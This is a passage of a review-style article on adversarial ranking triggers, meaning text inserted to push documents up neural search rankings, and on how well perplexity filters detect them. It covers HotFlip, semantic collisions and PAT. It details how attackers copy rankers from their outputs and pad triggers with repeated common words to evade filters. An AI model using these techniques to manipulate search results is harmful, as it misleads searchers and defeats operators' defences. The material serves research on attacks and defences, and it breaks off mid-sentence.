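# Fluency constraints on adversarial ranking triggers and whether perplexity filters detect them

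## Ranking triggers, perplexity and the filter built on it

An adversarial ranking trigger is a short text inserted into a document to make a neural search ranker place it higher than it deserves. A neural ranker is a trained language model that scores how relevant a document is to a query. The practice grew out of keyword stuffing in early web search, when site owners repeated popular search terms on a page to raise its ranking. Neural rankers respond to meaning as well as matching words, and the triggers that work on them can be as strange as a few unrelated words at the top of a page. Such text should be easy to catch because a language model gives it a low probability. Since 2020, attackers have therefore looked for triggers that read more naturally, and researchers have tested which filters still catch them.

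### Retrieval, reranking and a few added words

Search over millions of documents usually runs in two stages, because a large language model is too slow to read every document for every query. A fast method first selects a list of candidates. The usual choice in this research is BM25, a formula that scores a document higher for containing the query's words and gives rare words more weight. A neural ranker, called a reranker in this role, then scores each candidate again and puts the list in its final order. For example, *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) uses BM25 to retrieve up to 1,000 candidates per query from about 8.8 million web passages, then passes them to a reranker.

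*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) describes two common ways to build a model that compares texts. A reranker typically takes the query and document together as a single input and outputs a score, so every word of the document can interact with every word of the query. A dense retriever turns the query and document into separate vectors and measures how close they are. Because a document's vector does not depend on the query, the system can compute it ahead of time and search the whole collection by vector, so a dense retriever can handle the first stage.

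An attack on a reranker can work only if the doctored document is already among the candidates, which many experiments assume. To attack a dense retriever, it is enough to plant a passage whose vector lies close to those of many queries. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong and colleagues planted up to 500 such passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, and succeeded more than half the time even against the most resistant types of retriever.

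Rerankers are sensitive to very small additions to a passage. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) tested a reranker built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Adding three well-chosen words to the start of passages ranked below 50th in a list of 100 moved them, on average, into the top three. Additions had by far the largest effect at the start of the document. About half of the chosen words came from the query itself, as expected, since a ranker is supposed to reward them. The rest are harder to explain, such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane", which appeared for many different queries.

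Adding one word to a document can raise its rank. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) inserted the single word that best represents the query's overall meaning. When they used the ranker's internals to choose the position, the document rose in 91% of cases on a BERT reranker and in 65% on monoT5, a reranker built on Google's T5 model. Putting the word at the start, with no access to the ranker, raised the document in about 57% of cases on both. These rates count any rise, and the average gain in the best case was 13 places, so a single word rarely moves a page from the bottom of the list to the top.

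### HotFlip and its gibberish

Wang and colleagues found their words with a search that descends from a method for fooling text classifiers, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, devised. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, and the gradient of the model's output gives the direction in which a small change to that vector would raise the output fastest. HotFlip uses the gradient to guess what would happen if one token took the place of another. For a ranker with score $S$, the estimated gain from replacing the token $x_i$ with the token $v$ is

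$$(e_v - e_{x_i})^\top \, \nabla_{e_{x_i}} S,$$

where $e$ stands for a token's vector. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, where trial and error would need a separate run for each. To build a trigger, Wang and colleagues put placeholder tokens at the head of the document, swap in the most promising candidates, keep several good combinations in play (a beam search) and repeat until the score stops improving.

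The search takes whichever token has a vector pointing in a useful direction, whether or not it could follow the token before it, so nothing rewards text that makes sense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsense in multi-word triggers to updating each token separately. It is discussing the method that Wallace and colleagues built on HotFlip in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) to find a universal trigger, a single text that works on any input. When Wang and colleagues ran a search of this kind over a whole set of queries, the five words it produced included "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes" and "Wikipedia". They concede that such text is less natural than what other methods produce, but accept this because they also wanted to expose the ranker's biases.

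Ebrahimi and colleagues had already tried requiring natural text. When they moved from swapping letters to swapping words, they required the new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they left very common words alone. With these rules, their search fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those that the classifier otherwise got right. Replacing a word or two in a short review gives an attacker fewer options than adding words to a web page, so the figure does not carry over to ranking, but it is an early measure of how much requiring natural text can weaken an attack.

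HotFlip also needs the model's gradients, which search engine operators do not publish. Attackers usually get round this by training a surrogate ranker, their own copy of the target, on the rankings the target visibly produces. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) ran the attack of Wang and colleagues this way, with triggers of up to 12 tokens. With a good surrogate, the attack lifted 81% of documents ranked between 51st and 100th into the top ten. With a surrogate trained on other data, the share fell to 43%. Query insertion, which pastes the query at the start of the document and needs no model, lifted 87%. The gradient search did better than query insertion only on much less relevant documents, ranked around 1,000th, where it lifted 62% into the top ten, compared with 48% for query insertion.

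Results on dense retrievers are similar. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) cut the time for making one adversarial document from four hours to 15 minutes and found that the attack still works, though less well against newer retrievers. Its documents are no more readable than before. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes them as "extremely disorganized" and reports that a perplexity filter easily distinguishes them from genuine ones.

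### Perplexity and dilution

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads from left to right and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. For a text of $N$ tokens,

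$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 33 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens. The value depends on both the text and the scoring model. Chen and colleagues use GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, as does later work on product search.

Suppose a passage has 94 genuine tokens with an average surprise of 3.5 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 3% each. An attacker adds a trigger of six tokens at 8 nats each, a probability of about one in 3,000. (The sum ignores the effect of the trigger on the tokens after it.) The trigger is bizarre by any standard, yet the score of the whole passage hardly shows it:

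| Text that the filter scores | Average surprise (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The 94 genuine tokens alone | 3.50 | 33 |
| The passage with its trigger, 100 tokens | 3.77 | 43 |
| A 500-token page with the same trigger | 3.55 | 35 |
| The 10-token window that holds the whole trigger | 6.20 | about 490 |
| A 10-token window that holds half of the trigger | 4.85 | 128 |

Many genuine passages have a perplexity above 43. The ordinary text around a trigger dilutes its effect on perplexity, more so on longer pages. Bigdeli and colleagues measured similar averages. Their untouched documents from ranks 51 to 100 had a mean perplexity of 37, and pasting the query in front raised it to 45. Untouched documents from the far end of the list had a mean of 51, so the two groups of genuine documents differed by more than the pasted query added. HotFlip-style triggers raised the means much further,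 to 108 and 153, because twelve tokens of gibberish are too many for the rest of a short passage to dilute.

Scoring the text in pieces reduces the dilution. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) split a text into ten-token windows and flag it if any window scores above the limit. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this filter to product listings and web pages ranked by a language model. They use windows that do not overlap and judge the text by its highest-scoring window. As the table shows, a trigger split between two windows scores lower than one inside a single window. A trigger at the start of a page, where rankers are most sensitive, falls inside the first window if it is no longer than ten tokens. Their filter also stops after 1,024 tokens, so it misses anything appended to the end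 of a long listing.

A filter that measures perplexity over short windows needs a much higher limit than one that measures it over whole passages, to avoid rejecting genuine text. An average over ten tokens varies far more than an average over a hundred, and genuine pages contain plenty of short stretches that a language model predicts badly, such as part numbers, foreign names and lists of ingredients. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) names code, web addresses and mathematics as ordinary content with naturally high perplexity.

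### Thresholds and the genuine pages they cost

A perplexity filter discards every document that scores above a threshold. The threshold determines both the true positive rate, which is the share of doctored documents the filter catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of genuine documents it wrongly discards. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a filter that discarded every document would catch every trigger but be useless. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on how many triggers it catches at a false positive rate the search engine's operator can accept.

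That rate has to be very low, because nearly every document in a real list of results is genuine. In the lists that Chen and colleagues tested, at most three of up to 1,000 candidates were doctored. They first chose the perplexity threshold that worked best on an even mix of genuine and doctored documents. It was 44, just above the perplexity of the doctored passage in the worked example. On the realistic lists, this threshold discarded about 26% of the genuine documents, which for a full list means losing about 260 of them to remove one or two doctored ones.

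The filter discarded an average of 0.31 relevant documents per query, a loss that searchers would notice. Chen and colleagues measure ranking quality by mean reciprocal rank, which scores 1 when the first relevant document is at the top, one half when it is second and so on, with 0 if it is below tenth place. The attacks had lowered this figure from 0.39 to 0.36. The filter lowered it to 0.27, doing more than twice as much damage as the attacks. When they chose the threshold again to protect ranking quality, it rose to 472, where the filter discards almost no genuine documents but also catches almost no triggers.

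A common way to avoid this trap is to fix the false positive rate first and then derive the threshold from it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a threshold set this way on a collection of genuine emails. Yu and colleagues tuned their windowed filter together with two other detectors so that the whole system would wrongly flag at most 1% of honest texts in a validation set. The resulting perplexity threshold was 20,000, or 9.9 nats per token over a ten-token window. The trigger in the worked example would pass, since its worst window scores 490. So would ten such tokens in a row, which score about 3,000.

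A threshold set on one dataset may also be wrong for another. On another set of product descriptions, Yu and colleagues found that a threshold of about 8,757 would have been enough to hold the perplexity filter's false positives to 1%. The limit of 20,000 wrongly flagged only 0.23% there, so it let through more gibberish than necessary. They conclude that an operator must set the threshold on text from the setting where the filter will run. In a different application, Jain and colleagues found a threshold that was too strict. They set it at the highest perplexity in one collection of trigger-free prompts, so that it flagged none of them. On another collection of ordinary requests, the windowed filter flagged about 9%, a rate they call untenable if flagging means refusal.

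Yu and colleagues move a flagged listing to the bottom of the ranking and record which detector flagged it, so that the seller can appeal. For each defence that alters or demotes listings, they also report how many honest listings it pushes out of the top three. This is closer to what a seller would care about than a detection rate is.

### Spamicity, an older test for a different kind of spam

Studies of ranking triggers often report a second automatic check, the spamicity score, which dates from the era of keyword stuffing. *A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection* (Zhou, Pei and Tang, 2008) proposed it as a way to score how likely a page is to be spam without training a classifier on examples. The score builds on TF-IDF, a relevance score that multiplies how often a word occurs in a page by a weight that is larger for rarer words. Spammers can raise a page's TF-IDF score by repeating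 keywords with large weights. The spamicity score therefore divides the page's TF-IDF score by the highest score possible with the same keywords and the same total number of keyword occurrences. A page would reach that maximum by using every keyword once and using all the remaining occurrences for the rarest keyword.

If a page has ten keyword occurrences spread over four keywords, and the rarest has a weight of 6 and the others a weight of 2, a spammer can score at most 4.8, by using the rare word seven times. A page that uses it twice scores 2.8 and has a spamicity of 0.58, while one that uses it six times scores 4.4 and has a spamicity of 0.92. On 8,239 British web pages labelled by volunteers, a cut-off of about 0.65 worked best for this measure, though Zhou and colleagues leave the choice to the user. They also offer a more accurate variant that combines several signs of stuffing, including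 repetition in the title, invisible text and keywords in the web address.

Spamicity does not depend on word order, so shuffling a page leaves the TF-IDF version of the score unchanged. Six unrelated words that each occur once add no repetition to detect, while a fluent sentence that repeats the query's words may well raise the score. A low score is evidence against keyword stuffing but little help in judging whether a trigger is gibberish.

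### Fluency, readability and consistency

Papers on ranking attacks use different tests to call their triggers "natural", "fluent" or "imperceptible". Fluency means low perplexity under a language model, which does not guarantee that the text makes sense. Song and colleagues studied "semantic collisions", unrelated texts that a model scores as matching a query. They exploited the known tendency of language models to give low perplexity to common words repeated over and over. A meaningless string that ends in "to to to to" can therefore pass a perplexity filter.

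Readability is whether a text makes sense to a reader, and only a person or a language model asked to judge the text can assess it. Consistency is whether the trigger fits the text around it. A well-formed sentence about mortgage rates is fluent and readable, but out of place in an article about sleep. Perplexity detects some of this inconsistency because, as Jain and colleagues note, it also rises when a text does not follow logically from what came before. But the effect is probably strongest in the first few words of the out-of-place sentence, since the model can then use the new topic to predict the rest.

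How much a trigger appears to degrade a document can depend on the test. Bigdeli and colleagues asked human annotators to judge separately whether a document looked normal, with no obvious sign of manipulation, and how fluent it was. They also report a "readability" score, which is a school grade level where lower is better. For documents from ranks 51 to 100, the HotFlip-style triggers raised this score only from 9.8 to 10.7, while perplexity nearly tripled.

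## Semantic collisions: the first ranking attack designed to pass a perplexity filter (2020)

HotFlip produces gibberish because its search optimizes only for ranking. Song and colleagues built the first ranking attack that also optimizes for fluency, with the stated aim of passing a perplexity filter. Their semantic collisions reverse the usual attack on language models, which makes a small change that preserves a text's meaning but alters the model's output.

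The experiments covered four tasks: ranking news articles for a query, recognising paraphrases, choosing the next line of a conversation and picking the sentence that best summarises an article. Only the first is a search task, but the other results are relevant because the same perplexity filter worked much better on some tasks than on others.

### Similarity against likelihood

For a query $x$, the attacker looks for the text $c$ that maximises

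$$(1-\beta)\, S(x,c) + \beta \log P(c),$$

where $S$ is the target model's similarity score, $P(c)$ is the probability that a language model gives the text, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm of $P(c)$ is minus the total surprise of the tokens, so for a text of fixed length, raising it is the same as lowering perplexity. At $\beta = 0$ only the ranking counts. At $\beta = 1$ the search returns the most predictable text it can find, whatever the query.

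Between these extremes, a less likely word is chosen over a likelier one if it adds at least $\beta/(1-\beta)$ more to the similarity score for each nat by which its log-likelihood is lower. The most fluent version of the attack used $\beta = 0.015$ on news articles, so a word a thousand times less likely than its rival (6.9 nats) had to add only about 0.11 more. This is small compared with the gap between the best-matching genuine sentences, which scored 1.34 on average, and HotFlip's triggers, which scored −0.96, so the likelihood term was a fairly weak constraint.

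The attacker in these experiments has full access to the ranker's parameters. To keep the collisions unrelated to the query, Song and colleagues removed the query's content words from the vocabulary, along with the 500 to 2,000 words the model scored as most similar to the query. A real attacker has no reason to avoid these words, since query words help a document rank.

Song and colleagues checked the result with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning on a scale from −1 to 1. On the news data, the best-matching genuine sentences scored 0.17, while every kind of collision scored below zero.

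### Aggressive collisions: optimising with soft words

A search over words cannot take small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "ship" and "wheat". The aggressive version of the attack gets round this with soft words. Each position in the trigger holds a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, with weights that add up to one, and the ranker receives the weighted average of the words' vectors. The weights at position $t$ are

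$$\check{c}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t/\tau),$$

where $z_t$ contains one adjustable number per word and the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the weight concentrates on a few words. Because the weights are continuous, the gradient shows how to change all positions at once to raise the similarity score. HotFlip estimates the effect of one swap at a time.

After 30 gradient steps, a beam search turns the mixtures back into real words, working from left to right. At each position, it takes the 50 words with the highest weights, scores each with the chosen words to its left and the remaining mixtures to its right, and keeps the five best partial texts. The attack then moves a tenth of the weight at each position in the finished text to the rest of the vocabulary and starts again from the result. It stops when the score no longer improves. On the news data, the triggers were 30 tokens long. All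 versions of the attack took 10 to 60 seconds per trigger on one graphics card.

### Regularized collisions: a penalty and some padding

The regularized version adds a fluency penalty to the gradient steps. At each position the language model predicts the next word from the soft words before it, and the penalty is the cross-entropy between the mixture at that position and this prediction:

$$\Omega = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(\check{c}_t,\; P(w_t \mid \check{c}_{1:t-1})\big).$$

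The penalty is small when the mixture puts most of its weight on words the language model rates as likely. But it affects only the soft words and, through them, the list of candidates for each position. The beam search that follows scores those candidates by similarity alone, which may explain why the penalty on its own left too much gibberish.

Song and colleagues therefore added a second device, which exploits the low perplexity of repeated common words. They forced part of the trigger, such as its second half, to consist only of very frequent English words. Their released code uses just five: "the", "of", "and", "a" and "to". For the conversation task, the code fills the last two-thirds of the trigger with them. On news articles, the regularized triggers were 60 tokens long, so the attack could still choose 30 tokens freely, as many as in the aggressive version, and the other 30 were padding.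 Song and colleagues concede that the padding makes the text even less fluent to a reader.

### Natural collisions: steering a language model

The natural version writes the trigger one word at a time, as a language model normally does. At each step, the language model scores every possible next word. Five gradient steps then adjust these scores to favour words that would raise the similarity to the query. The attack takes the 150 words with the highest adjusted scores, ranks them by the joint objective and keeps the ten best partial texts. The adjustment saves time because the attack would otherwise have to run the ranker once for every word in the vocabulary at every step.

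The language model has to share the ranker's vocabulary, so for the news task Song and colleagues trained another copy of BERT to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. Their code also penalises words already in the trigger, which keeps the natural version out of the repetitive loops that the regularized version exploits.

Much of the fluency comes from the shortlist of 150 words rather than from $\beta$. Words with very low probability under the language model rarely reach the shortlist, and the joint objective scores only shortlisted words. In the experiment on Quora questions, the natural version ran with $\beta$ set to zero, so only the shortlist constrained fluency.

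The three versions produced very different triggers for the query "heroic acts". The aggressive trigger begins "colossal helmet vedic bro axes resembling neighbours lead floods blacksmith". The regularized one begins "recorded health and man execution followed, applause prompted" and ends in a long run of words like "of a the a of the a". The natural one includes "the japanese ship carrying the cargo of wheat from australia to sydney", which is grammatical but makes no sense because Sydney is in Australia. It also mentions a fighter killed in action "for his feat", so it has some connection to heroism. Natural collisions had the highest BERTScore of the three on the news data, at −0.11.

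### Why repeated common words get low perplexity

Words such as "of" and "the" are so common that a language model gives them a reasonable probability almost anywhere, and repetition makes them even more predictable. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated, for most of the phrases they tried, including random ones. Song and colleagues cite this paper as the source of their padding trick.

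Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens, using a model about the size of GPT-2 Large. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, one of which was random strings of words, and repeated each sentence 100 times. A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further repetitions raised it until it levelled off, and it rose faster for genuine sentences than for random strings. They attribute this to the model learning to copy from its context. For example, once "oranges" has followed "I love", the model can easily predict it the next time "I love" appears.

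*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces this repetition to repetitive passages in the training text and shows that a model trained to ignore such passages can escape the loop. The effect persists in newer models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated a sentence about a cemetery and found that the token probabilities quickly approached their maximum.

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues report that about 0.02% of sentences in a large collection of Wikipedia articles repeat the one before. But a perplexity filter can't tell whether text is predictable because it is well written or because it repeats itself.

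*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of repeating the final token in 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Repeating it once raised the perplexity of 70% of the passages, since the repeated token is unexpected. Repeating it nine times raised the perplexity of only about 0.5% of them. With twelve repetitions, mean perplexity fell from 412 to 35, and repeating the last ten tokens twelve times lowered it to 4.8. An attacker therefore needs a run of repeated words, because a single repetition usually raises perplexity.

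The padding lowers the trigger's average surprise per token, much as the ordinary text of a page dilutes a trigger. Suppose the 30 free tokens of a regularized collision carry 8 nats of surprise each, a perplexity of about 2,980 on their own. Once a language model has picked up the pattern in the padding, only five words are plausible at each padding position, which adds about 1.6 nats per token if they are equally likely. The average over all 60 tokens is 4.8 nats, a perplexity of about 120. The free tokens are as improbable as before, but the perplexity of the whole trigger is now within the range of many short genuine texts.

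A filter could also reject text that is too predictable. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.4 for human text and about 1.5 for text that a model generated by searching for the most likely continuation, which tends to repeat itself. But a lower limit on perplexity would miss regularized collisions, because the perplexities of their two halves average out to an ordinary value.

Scoring the two halves of a regularized collision separately would expose it if it appeared on its own, because one half has a perplexity near 2,980 and the other near 5. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits a text into two chunks and flags it if their perplexities differ too much or if the higher one is too high. Inside a long article, each chunk would again contain mostly genuine text, so the filter would need to use much smaller chunks.

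Padding also makes a trigger easier to detect with other checks. *Order-Disorder* (2022) ran passages through the online grammar checker Grammarly, which reported 77 issues for untouched passages, 88 for those with natural collisions and 114 for those with aggressive collisions. The count was highest, at 137, for passages with regularized collisions, which do the most to exploit perplexity.

### Lifting irrelevant news articles

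The ranking experiment used 50 query topics and articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The target was Birch, a system that retrieves 1,000 candidates with an extended form of BM25 and reorders them with BERT. For each topic, Song and colleagues picked irrelevant articles that Birch had ranked between 900th and 1,000th and inserted a collision into each. The collisions contained no query words and so did not change the articles' BM25 scores, which means that any rise in rank came from BERT.

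| Trigger | Articles lifted into the top 10 | Articles lifted into the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Aggressive | 49.9% | 86.7% |
| Regularized | 20.6% | 69.7% |
| Natural | 12.3% | 60.6% |

The fluency constraint weakened the attack most at the top of the list, which matters most to a searcher. The natural version got a quarter as many articles into the top ten as the aggressive one, but about 70% as many into the top 100. Song and colleagues suggest that search is a hard case for fluent collisions because query topics are short phrases with a narrow meaning. On conversations, the natural version still ranked first among 20 candidate replies 86% of the time. On news articles, both constrained versions easily beat HotFlip, which had no fluency constraint. Their better method of searching for collisions more than made up for the restriction.

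Birch's design also helped the attacker. As *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains, Birch scores each sentence of an article separately and combines the highest sentence scores with the article's original retrieval score. One sentence that BERT scores very highly can therefore raise an article's rank even if the rest of the article is irrelevant. News articles are long. *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (2019), which introduced this way of scoring, reports an average of 43 sentences per document in one news collection.

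The results were much weaker on a ranker that reads the whole text at once. *Order-Disorder* adapted the three kinds of collision to a BERT reranker for short web passages and inserted them into five of the least relevant passages among the top 1,000 for each query. Aggressive collisions lifted 13.4% of the passages into the top 100, regularized ones 10.8% and natural ones 9.1%, compared with 89.8% for pasting in the query. Nearly every collision still improved its passage's rank, with average gains of more than 600 places, but few passages got near the top.

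*Order-Disorder* attributes the difference to Birch's focus on key sentences. Length may be another reason, as the paper describes its triggers as six words long, while the original collisions had 30 to 60 tokens. Either way, the high success rates on news articles do not hold for rerankers in general. Fluency reduced success by about the same proportion in both tests. The natural version reached the top 100 about 68% as often as the aggressive one in the new test, compared with 70% on news articles. But both versions succeeded far less often in the new test, and neither reached the top 20 more than 0.2% of the time.

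### How much genuine text the filter discards

To test the perplexity filter, Song and colleagues scored collisions and genuine text with GPT-2. For each kind of collision, they set the threshold so that the filter caught 90% of the collisions, then measured how much genuine text it discarded. The last column of the table gives the value of $\beta$ that the natural version used on each task.

| Genuine text | Aggressive | Regularized | Natural | $\beta$, natural version |
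|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, for ranking | 0.8% | 29.3% | 13.7% | 0.015 |
| Sentences from news, for paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.0% | 47.5% | 94.9% | 0.05 |
| Quora questions, for paraphrase | 0.0% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 0 |
| Lines of conversation | 5.2% | 76.5% | 93.8% | 0.15 |
| News articles, for summaries | 3.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% | 0.02 |

The aggressive version is easy to filter on every task. According to the abstract, the constrained versions "evade perplexity-based filtering", but whether they do depends on the task.

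A filter that discarded text at random would have to discard 90% of the genuine text to catch 90% of the collisions. The perplexity filter did worse than that against natural collisions on MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs from news stories, and on conversations. In both cases the collisions were typically more predictable, and so lower in perplexity, than what people had written, so it is fair to say they evaded the filter.

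That judgment is only partly fair on the ranking data. A GPT-2 perplexity filter that catches 90% of natural collisions discards 13.7% of the genuine text, so perplexity does separate the two. Catching only 80% would still discard 10.9% of the genuine text, or 17.8% for regularized collisions. Doctored documents are so rare that few search engine operators could accept losses like these. The paper does not report how many collisions the filter would catch at a false positive rate of 1%, which is the figure an operator would want.

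Ranking was also the only task on which regularized collisions were harder to filter than natural ones. It had the longest padding, at 30 tokens, and one of the lowest values of $\beta$ for natural collisions. The regularized version also put more articles into the top ten, so an attacker who cared only about rank and evading the GPT-2 filter would have chosen it, even though its text was obvious nonsense.

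The genuine text matters because the threshold has to sit above the perplexity of most of it. MRPC sentences appear without their surrounding story and are full of names and figures that GPT-2 cannot predict. For a sentence about the management of a company called PCCW, the natural collision reads "in 1989 and joined the new york giants in 1990". This is a fragment of the kind of biography common on Wikipedia, and it is far more predictable than the PCCW sentence. The conversations are short and casual, and some are ungrammatical. One speaker's lines include "i have a children and a dogs".

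Text length and punctuation also affect perplexity. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that good Wikipedia passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and that longer ones scored lower. Removing only the last punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives an extreme example in Chinese, where adding a long string of nonsense before a sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.2 to 5.9. If a filter compares a 35-token trigger with genuine text of another length, the difference in perplexity is partly due to length.

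Genuine text is only part of the explanation, because the attacker's settings also changed from task to task. The natural version was hardest to filter on the two tasks with the highest $\beta$ and easiest on the two with the lowest. Similarity scales differ between tasks, so the same $\beta$ does not always exert the same pressure towards fluency. Still, the pattern makes it hard to tell how much of the spread is due to the genuine text.

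The regularized version gives a cleaner comparison because its $\beta$ stayed between 0.80 and 0.85. Its losses still ranged from 15.8% to 76.5%. Padding made up the largest share of the trigger on conversations, which may explain some of the gap. MRPC and the Quora questions had the same $\beta$, trigger length and share of padding, but the filter discarded three times as much genuine text on MRPC. This comparison is also imperfect, since the two tasks used different target models and language models. Still, plain questions such as "How can I slowly lose weight?" seem easier to tell from a collision than sentences full of unfamiliar names.

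A later experiment kept the attack and the filter the same and changed the collection. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) planted documents meant to spoil a question-answering system's answers, then measured how often a planted document had higher perplexity than a genuine one. Chance is 0.5. The rate was 0.55 on a collection of general questions, 0.76 on questions that require several documents, and 0.20 on financial text. Genuine financial documents had a mean perplexity of 20, against 11 for the planted ones, so the filter would have removed the genuine documents first.

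In November 2026, *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* still used GPT-2 as a test filter on two standard search collections. In both, the planted documents had a higher average perplexity than the genuine ones, but their perplexities overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them.

Song and colleagues also scored each collision by itself, whereas a search engine would first have to find it within an article. At the 3.5 nats per token assumed earlier, a genuine article of 43 sentences with 27 tokens each has a perplexity of 33. Adding 30 tokens of gibberish at 8 nats each raises it to 37. A filter that scores whole articles would probably miss even an aggressive collision.

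Checking every sentence avoids the dilution but gives the filter more chances to wrongly flag a genuine article. If a filter wrongly flags 0.8% of genuine sentences, and does so independently, it will flag at least one sentence in 29% of genuine articles. At a false positive rate of 13.7%, it will flag almost every genuine article. Errors in real articles probably cluster, so the true figures would be lower, but a small per-sentence false positive rate can still lead a filter to flag many genuine long documents.

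### Other rankers and attackers who know the filter

Song and colleagues left for future work any attack made without access to the ranker. They tested on two other tasks whether collisions made for one model also work on another. Between 39% and 77% worked when both models had started from the same pretrained model. None of the paraphrase collisions made for BERT worked on RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining.

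*Order-Disorder* later ran the transfer test on rankers. Natural collisions made for one BERT reranker lifted 8.2% of passages into the top 100 on a larger BERT reranker, compared with 1.8% for aggressive collisions and 0.4% for regularized ones. On a reranker built on MiniLM, a small model, natural collisions lifted 3.8%, and the other two types each lifted less than 1%. This is possibly because an unconstrained search exploits quirks of one particular model, while a language model keeps the trigger closer to text that many rankers have learned from. If so, requiring fluency weakens an attack less when the attacker cannot see the target, though these success rates are all low.

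Song and colleagues discuss two other defences but tested neither. One is to include collisions in the ranker's training data, which would be slow because each collision needs its own search. The other is a classifier trained to tell human writing from machine-generated text. They expect it might catch their collisions if the attacker does not know about it, but they argue that anyone testing a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. An attacker with the classifier could use its output to guide the search, just as the joint objective already uses a language model's probabilities.

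The paper did not test the perplexity filter against an attacker who knew how it worked. The filter used GPT-2, but on the news data the search for triggers was guided by the BERT model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker who knew this could score finished triggers with GPT-2 and keep only those that pass, or raise $\beta$ until enough of them do. Either approach would probably reduce the triggers' ranking power. The paper reports only one value of $\beta$ for each version and task, so it does not measure the size of this reduction.

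## Short triggers that must also fit the page (2022)

Song and colleagues needed the ranker's parameters to make their collisions, and they wrote each one without considering the article it would be added to. A fluent sentence about a ship carrying wheat still looks odd at the top of a page about income tax. Liu, Kang and colleagues addressed both problems in *Order-Disorder* with the Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger method (PAT). PAT designs triggers on a copy of the ranker and scores each word for its effect on ranking, its fluency and its fit with the passage. The triggers are six words long and usually go at the front of the passage.

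The attacker in this setting can query the search engine and see the order of the results, but not their scores or the ranker's design, parameters or training data.

### Copying a ranker from its rankings

A ranked list shows which of two passages the target ranks higher, but not how far apart their scores are. For each query, Liu and colleagues took the target's top 25 passages and four others from its list, which makes 406 pairs. They did this for nearly 7,000 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries and web passages, and got about 2.7 million training examples.

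Their surrogate is a BERT reranker that learns from these pairs. It reads each passage with the query and produces scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(q, p_i, p_j) = -\,y \cdot \log \mathrm{softmax}(s_i - s_j).$$

Each score has two components, one for each order of the pair, and $y$ marks the order in the target's list. The loss is small when the surrogate scores the target's order much higher than the reverse.

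The targets were two rerankers trained on MS MARCO, one built on BERT-Large and one on MiniLM. On average, the surrogates shared 71% of their top ten results with the BERT-Large reranker and 77% with the MiniLM one. Two rankers that Liu and colleagues trained identically except for the random seed shared 75%, so the surrogates could not be expected to match their targets much more closely.

Triggers worked much better when they were designed on a copy of the target ranker. They lifted 10.2% of passages into MiniLM's top 50, compared with 2.4% for triggers designed on a similar ranker trained only on MS MARCO's own training data. Results varied when the copy was of a different ranker. Triggers made for MiniLM worked nearly as well on BERT-Large as BERT-Large's own, but when triggers made for BERT-Large were used on MiniLM, the share of passages reaching the top 100 fell from 15.2% to 6.0%.

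### Scoring each word three ways

PAT sets the doctored passage against an anchor, which is the text of the top three results joined together. It looks for the trigger $t$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(q,\; t \oplus p,\; \mathcal{A}),$$

where $t \oplus p$ is the passage with the trigger in front and $\mathcal{A}$ is the anchor. This is the surrogate's training loss put to a new use: the attack tries to make the surrogate prefer the doctored passage to the best genuine results. The anchor also supplies vocabulary. PAT gives a head start to words from the anchor and to 200 words that the surrogate associates with the query, whereas Song and colleagues had banned words of this kind.

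The search itself closely follows the one for natural collisions, with BERT as the language model and gradient steps that favour words likely to help beat the anchor. The main change is in how PAT ranks partial triggers. For each candidate $t$, made up of the words chosen so far and one new word, it computes

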